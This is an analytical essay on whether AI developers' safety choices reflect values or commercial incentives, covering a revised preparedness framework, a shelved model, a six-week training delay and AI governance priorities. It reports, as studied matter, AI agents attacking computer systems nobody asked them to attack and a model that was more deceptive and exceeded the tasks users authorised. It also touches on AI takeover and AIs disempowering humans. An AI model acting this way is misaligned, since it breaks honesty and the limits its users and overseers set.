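In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

If one company's caution achieves little once a rival has released something dangerous, it is reasonable for a developer to reserve the right to relax its safeguards in response. But if every developer does this, the least careful one could set the standard for all. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping strict safeguards for a year. The chance that all five keep them is about 59%. Otherwise, at least one relaxes its safeguards, which gives the others an excuse to relax theirs.

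In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's whether or not its rivals did the same. Limiting the speed of progress would require the whole industry to take part, and Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

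American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

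A joint slowdown could appeal to selfish companies as well as conscientious ones. In the simple arms race, both sides do better if neither arms, whatever they care about. Similarly, AI companies could save a lot of money on computers if they all slowed down together, and customers would wait longer for better models whether the companies feared catastrophe or wanted higher profits. So asking for a waiver is weak evidence of moral concern. But a company that refuses to slow down alone may still be sincerely concerned, because it could lose its position without making anyone safer.

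### OpenAI's shelved model

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

OpenAI gave up an expected release, which is some evidence that its standards matter. But few businesses want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, and after the earlier attacks another incident could have brought lawsuits. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably did not lose much time.

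The episode fits Barnett's original distinction between aligned AI and moral AI. Customers want systems that do as they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment. Shelving a popular model because it might harm people who weren't customers would be much better evidence of moral concern.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

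Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Because talent is so scarce in the field, this may have been a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost the company very roughly $0.8 billion in revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford this. The loss would be more serious if customers left for a rival and didn't come back.

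Several commercial motives could also explain the delay:

- **Theft.** Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run it without paying Anthropic. Better security protects the company's property as well as the public.
- **Liability.** Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that cared only about its own survival would take precautions too.
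- **Reputation.** Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.
- **Customers.** Buyers may prefer a careful supplier, but they also want better models. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, describes startups that were worried by the companies' pledges to slow down.

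The sale of shares is harder to assess. Anthropic confidentially submitted draft papers for the sale on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), so Amodei knew it was likely when he called for a slowdown in September. Days after that call, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before the sale, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). That suggests commercial pressure was strong, although the article reports only that Anthropic was considering a release.

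Amodei announced the delay eleven days after trading began, too late to attract buyers in the original sale. But investors may already have known about it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) describes a delay of more than a month that the company disclosed in October. The article doesn't name the model or give the dates, so this may or may not have been the same delay.

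Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been rewarding the delay, but they may also have been responding to rumours that the company had found new ways to defeat encryption. Even if the delay did raise the price, Amodei may not have expected it to. The company had told investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue, though companies selling shares usually list as many risks as they can.

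### How much the delay achieved

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI may be far smaller, because research continues while the training run is delayed and the model can then be trained with better methods. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

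Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses each much more capable new model to develop the next. The group estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a repeated wait has a larger effect than a single pause.

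A company can make a real sacrifice and still barely change the outcome. The size of the sacrifice is evidence about the company's motives, but not about whether those motives shape the future. The number of days gained is better evidence of that, and it gives little support to Dai's side in the case of Anthropic's delay.

### A refusal that lost a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that values can override commercial pressure. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation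 in September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

By refusing, Anthropic risked losing a large customer and made other customers nervous, with no obvious reward. The refusal may still have pleased employees and some buyers, and Anthropic may not have expected such a harsh response. The government could also turn to other suppliers. A company can act on principle without changing much, as with the mill owner whose rival would have lengthened the working day anyway.

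Amodei believes that one company's example can change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the same practice afterward. This is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's success, but the mechanism is plausible. Drago mentions that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher more than a billion dollars. If such people refuse to work for reckless companies, those companies have a financial reason to be more careful.

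In that case moral beliefs work through the labour market, and it makes little sense to ask whether values or economic forces were responsible. But the researchers have this influence only while companies need them. Anthropic warns in its filing to investors that its models already write much of its code and increasingly perform its research.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A company will accept a safety measure if

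v + b ≥ c

The variable v is how much a company's leaders value safety for its own sake, b is the commercial benefit they expect, and c is the commercial cost. Suppose a delay costs $0.8 billion and brings $1 billion in goodwill. A company with no moral concern would accept it, so v could be zero. If a company accepts a delay that costs $5 billion and brings the same goodwill, v must be at least $4 billion.

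The most informative cases are therefore expensive measures with little commercial benefit. One would be a measure that the company kept secret, which couldn't improve its reputation, though outside evaluators might reveal it years later. Another would be a delay that continued after a rival released a much better model. Commercial explanations would be harder to believe if Anthropic extended its delay at that point, and easier to believe if it cut the delay short without having met its own standards.

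The hardest test may be whether a company limits the use of AI to build better AI. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a plan to rely on this use of AI, with a warning that the business would lose to its rivals if it failed. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The November delay is slight evidence against that conclusion, but it lasted only six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) argues more generally in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

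### From months to centuries

Values have an unusually good chance of withstanding commercial pressure at Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires the company to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of its board. Its founders control just over half the votes on most other matters. If Anthropic gave in to commercial pressure, we should expect less resistance from ordinary companies, which may give in even if Anthropic does not.

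A short record can also hide the effect of competition, just as it can hide one tradition slowly outgrowing another. If caution slows a company's growth by five percentage points a year, a careful company that starts with the same revenue as a careless one has 49% of their combined revenue after one year but only about 8% after fifty. An observer in 2026 can see only the beginning of such a process, and can't tell whether customers, employees or new laws will eventually make caution profitable.

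But a few months could matter for centuries if one company gained a decisive lead and locked in the values its leaders held then, before further competition could weaken them.

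## What each view implies for AI governance priorities

The positions in the dispute mostly concern how good the future will be if civilisation survives. A reasonable objection to using them to set priorities is that ensuring survival comes first.

### Survival and quality

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the two aims with a simple formula:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a takeover by AI with worthless goals. F is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. In MacAskill's example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible one.

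Ensuring survival would raise S to 100% and the expected value from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Ensuring quality would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ensuring survival.

The ratio between the two gains is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S), which varies enormously with the inputs.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from ensuring survival | Gain from ensuring quality | Ratio |
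|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

More is at stake in improving the future's quality than in ensuring survival whenever S, the probability that we survive, is greater than F, the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best we could achieve. If F is 10%, this holds if the risk of catastrophe is below 90%, as MacAskill points out in the LessWrong comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*.

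The low value of F matters most, and many people would not accept it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, describes a society of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace. Common sense suggests this is close to ideal. If it is, and humanity would probably get there, F might be 90%. Ensuring survival would then gain 18 points and ensuring quality only 8. MacAskill's figure depends on the view that the best futures would be far better than the society described.

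The formula also assumes that the risk of catastrophe is unrelated to how good the future would be if we survive. In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The average risk is still 20%, and the average F is still 10%. But 95% of preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so preventing one saves a future worth only 1.9% on average. Ensuring survival then gains about 0.4 points instead of 2.

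A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objected that competition causes both AI risk and much of human progress, so a world that needs saving might turn out very well. MacAskill replied that past success is an unclear guide. Liberal societies did well partly because they were good at science and economic growth, and he doesn't expect those strengths to distinguish one society from another in future.

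Even if more is at stake in the quality of the future than in survival, people may not know how to improve that quality. Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that we know the likeliest threats to survival and some ways to reduce them, but have little evidence about how to guide a civilisation over centuries. A measure that helps in one plausible future may do harm in another. Derek Shiller replied in the comments that technology, especially AI, should help people design lasting institutions. If it does, badly designed institutions could also last.

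MacAskill and Trammell guess that quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. Starting from the ratio of 36, work on quality would do between 3.6 and 360 times as much good as work on survival for the same effort. Starting from 1.9, the range is 0.19 to 19 times. Their best guess is that quality has about 100 times as much at stake and that the other two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these guesses make work on quality about 100 times as valuable, but MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it deserves at least roughly equal priority. They evidently trust this multiplication less than the history of AI safety, which also looked hopeless until years of research and new organisations gave people something to fund.

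### A ranking from each position

Barnett thinks consumer demand will shape most of the future. If he is right, the top priority for AI governance is who owns AI, because the owners' wants will determine what it produces. Taxes and legal liability come next, since they can make harm unprofitable without changing anyone's morals. Suppose an AI system saves its owner $10 million but does $50 million of damage to other people. If the owner has a 10% chance of having to pay for the damage, the expected cost is $5 million, so using the system is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable only if that chance is above 20%. But liability protects only victims who can sue, so it wouldn't help digital minds unless the law let them, or someone acting for them, do so.

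On Assadi's view, agreements between states come first, because a country that taxes a profitable practice may drive it abroad. Dai's view implies that the first priority is time for reflection, followed by making AI competent at philosophy. Keeping decisions reversible and protecting digital minds would then limit the harm from any remaining errors.

If institutions can correct most errors, the main task is to include AI in them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs will otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering the other. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides would gain more from trade than from fighting.

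| What matters most | First priority | Second | Third | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer demand | Broad ownership of AI | Liability and taxes on harm | Legal rights for AIs | Moral persuasion |
| Competition | Agreements between states | Limits on seizing resources | Defensive technology | Taxes in one country alone |
| Philosophical error | Time for reflection | AI that is good at philosophy | Reversible decisions and protection for digital minds | Faster growth |
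| Institutions that correct errors | Property and contract rights for AIs | Safe ways to give AIs a vote | Protection for courts and elections | An agreed plan for the far future |
| Bargaining between groups | Power spread among people with different values | Contracts that groups can enforce | Protection against threats | Getting everyone to share one morality |

These rankings are inferences, and the people who hold the positions might not accept them. Barnett and Assadi, for example, support economic rights for AIs. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people. Assadi adds in *The case for AI property rights* that companies would have to persuade their AIs to hand over some of their wages, which would give companies another commercial reason to solve alignment.

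Someone who worries mainly about moral error would start instead with a right not to be needlessly harmed. Salib and Goldstein think this right would do little for human safety, but it might matter most to the AIs themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that companies will train AIs not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. It also warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could make it harder for humans to stay in control.

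### Shaping the character of AI

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compares designing AI's character to choosing a personality for the world's workforce. At one extreme, an AI would be a tool like a hammer and do whatever its user wanted. At the other, it would pursue its own goals and help people only when it wanted to. MacAskill favours something in between, an AI that cares about others in broad and uncontroversial ways. It might ask a user to think about who could get hurt, but it wouldn't promote a particular moral theory.

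Barnett doubts that people want moral advice, but this could partly get around that problem because people would hear the advice while asking for help with something else. It could also spread a mistaken morality to everyone at once. Wiblin objects that people may be disturbed if an AI nudges them towards values they don't share. A handful of companies would choose those values, and people who had relied on the AI's advice since childhood might find its mistakes hard to notice.

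Forethought would like AI to be morally uncertain and to want to do whatever is good, instead of following a fixed list of values. An AI that reasons about morality in a slightly wrong way may correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. However, an AI that revises its own morality is harder to predict and control, so Forethought doubts that companies will build one.

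Dai complains that the companies' alignment teams have almost no professional philosophers, which he compares to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. Hiring philosophers may help less than the comparison suggests because, as Dai admits, ethics lacks the kind of settled results that engineers can learn from physics and apply.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI to follow legal rules made by legitimate institutions. Companies would then have less say over AI's morality, and citizens could change it by changing the law. But laws can be badly wrong. In 1850, American law required officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and an AI that obeyed the law would have helped catch them.

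### Rules for claiming resources in space

The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of that energy could outgrow all its rivals without a war. Forethought fears that the default rule will be "seizers keepers", under which whoever grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely. Since 2015, American law has let citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids.

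Forethought suggests temporary limits, such as an agreement among states that nobody may harness most of the sun's output or claim most of the reachable galaxies this century. The limits might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. Few governments expect rapid space settlement soon, so they might agree to such limits now without much resistance.

Assadi and Dai both have reason to like this idea, because it would restrain competition and postpone a decision that people don't yet know how to make. But states might not keep to it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in the series, says he doesn't expect binding treaties on space to hold. If only some countries complied, they would leave more for those that didn't.

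Even a rule that held might be the wrong one. For example, dividing the galaxies equally among people alive today would leave out later generations and digital minds. Forethought would therefore have major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless renewed. Intelsat, an international satellite network, began under interim agreements, and permanent ones replaced them about nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

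Expiry dates have drawbacks too. Countries might spend heavily to gain influence before each renewal. Expiry also can't undo everything done under the old rule. For example, a probe sent to another galaxy at close to the speed of light would be hard to recall.

### Spreading power widely

MacAskill told Wiblin that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and would reflect less without equals to argue with. Forethought suggests training AI to refuse to help with coups and buying military AI from several suppliers. MacAskill would also rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligent AI than have one country build it alone. If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship, the chance that all five would do so is about 0.03%. The real risk is higher, because AI could weaken all five in the same way.

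Spreading power can also spread the means of destruction. If 20 groups each have a 1% chance of releasing a weapon that kills everyone, the total risk is about 18%. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without that government is worth 100 as long as humanity survives, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Accepting becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds 5%. At an 18% risk, refusing has an expected value of 82.

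Another reason MacAskill gives for feeling torn about centralisation is that dividing power doesn't automatically improve the odds of an excellent future. If a great future requires three independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, all three will go right only 12.5% of the time. A single ruler with a 50% chance of getting everything right would do better. This is a poor argument for dictatorship if, as MacAskill believes, dictators are less likely than other people to have good values.

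The coalition has a similar problem. Wiblin pointed out that an international AI project might have to shut down its competitors to stay safe, which would create the kind of monopoly MacAskill wants to avoid. MacAskill agreed that this was the main worry.

### When to pause

In April 2026, Dai and Forethought's Tom Davidson debated the timing of an AI pause in the same forum thread as Moorhouse. Dai wanted to pause immediately, so that people could make AI better at philosophy before it transformed other fields. Without a pause, Dai thought, AI might even set philosophy back by convincing people of plausible but bad ideas.

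Davidson thought a pause could be ten times more useful once AI could help with such work, so he preferred an international pause in two years to an immediate one. He said pausing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Dai asked why there could be only one pause.

If an early pause is worth 1 and a later one is worth 10, the early pause is worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. Dai thought an early pause would increase that chance by setting a precedent and creating the means to enforce a later one. Davidson agreed that this was possible, but feared that people would see no concrete benefit and refuse to pause again. Their disagreement was therefore partly about politics, and better philosophy wouldn't settle that part.

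Any pause has to be enforced on people who don't want it. Forethought notes that laws against improving software are hard to enforce, and that a country that secretly continued might overtake one that kept its promise. Physical limits are easier to check. For example, the United States could cap the number of power stations it builds each year and wait to see whether China does the same.

A pause lasting decades has other drawbacks. People alive now could die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. The authority enforcing the pause would also have to decide when humanity was wise enough to continue. If its members were confident in a mistaken morality, they could extend the pause until everyone else accepted it.

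### How much depends on who is right

A donor who can't tell which position is right can still compare measures. The table below gives invented scores for how much good the same effort would do on each measure if economic forces, philosophical error or self-correcting institutions mattered most, in that order. The last three columns give the weighted average for someone who is 60% confident in one position and 20% in each of the others.

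| Measure | Scores | 60% economic forces | 60% philosophical error | 60% institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing AI and spreading its ownership | 9, 1, 4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Making AI good at philosophy | 1, 10, 2 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Spreading power widely | 6, 5, 8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Expiry dates for major laws and treaties | 4, 8, 6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| A pause lasting decades | 1, 10, −3 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

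If the donor could score 4 by spending the money elsewhere, spreading power and setting expiry dates are worthwhile in all three columns. Taxing AI is worthwhile unless the donor mainly fears philosophical error, and the pause and the work on AI's philosophy are worthwhile only in that case.

Either option can still be worthwhile if the donor thinks Dai is probably wrong. If the donor splits the remaining confidence equally between the other two positions, work on AI's philosophy becomes worthwhile at about 29% confidence in Dai's view, and the long pause at about 45%. The pause requires more confidence because it does harm if institutions would have corrected the errors anyway.

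The case for spreading power is less secure than it looks. Assadi could object that more independent actors mean more competition. If that objection lowered the first score for spreading power from 6 to −2, the average for a donor who mainly believes in economic forces would fall from 6.2 to 1.4. That donor should support spreading power only alongside agreements that restrain the competitors.

The averages also depend on only one position being right. If people need both good values and the freedom to act on them, the effects of the two may multiply, as those of power and motive did in the imagined reform. Doubling either would then double the value of the future, so a donor should begin with whichever is cheaper to double, even if the other did more to shape the past.
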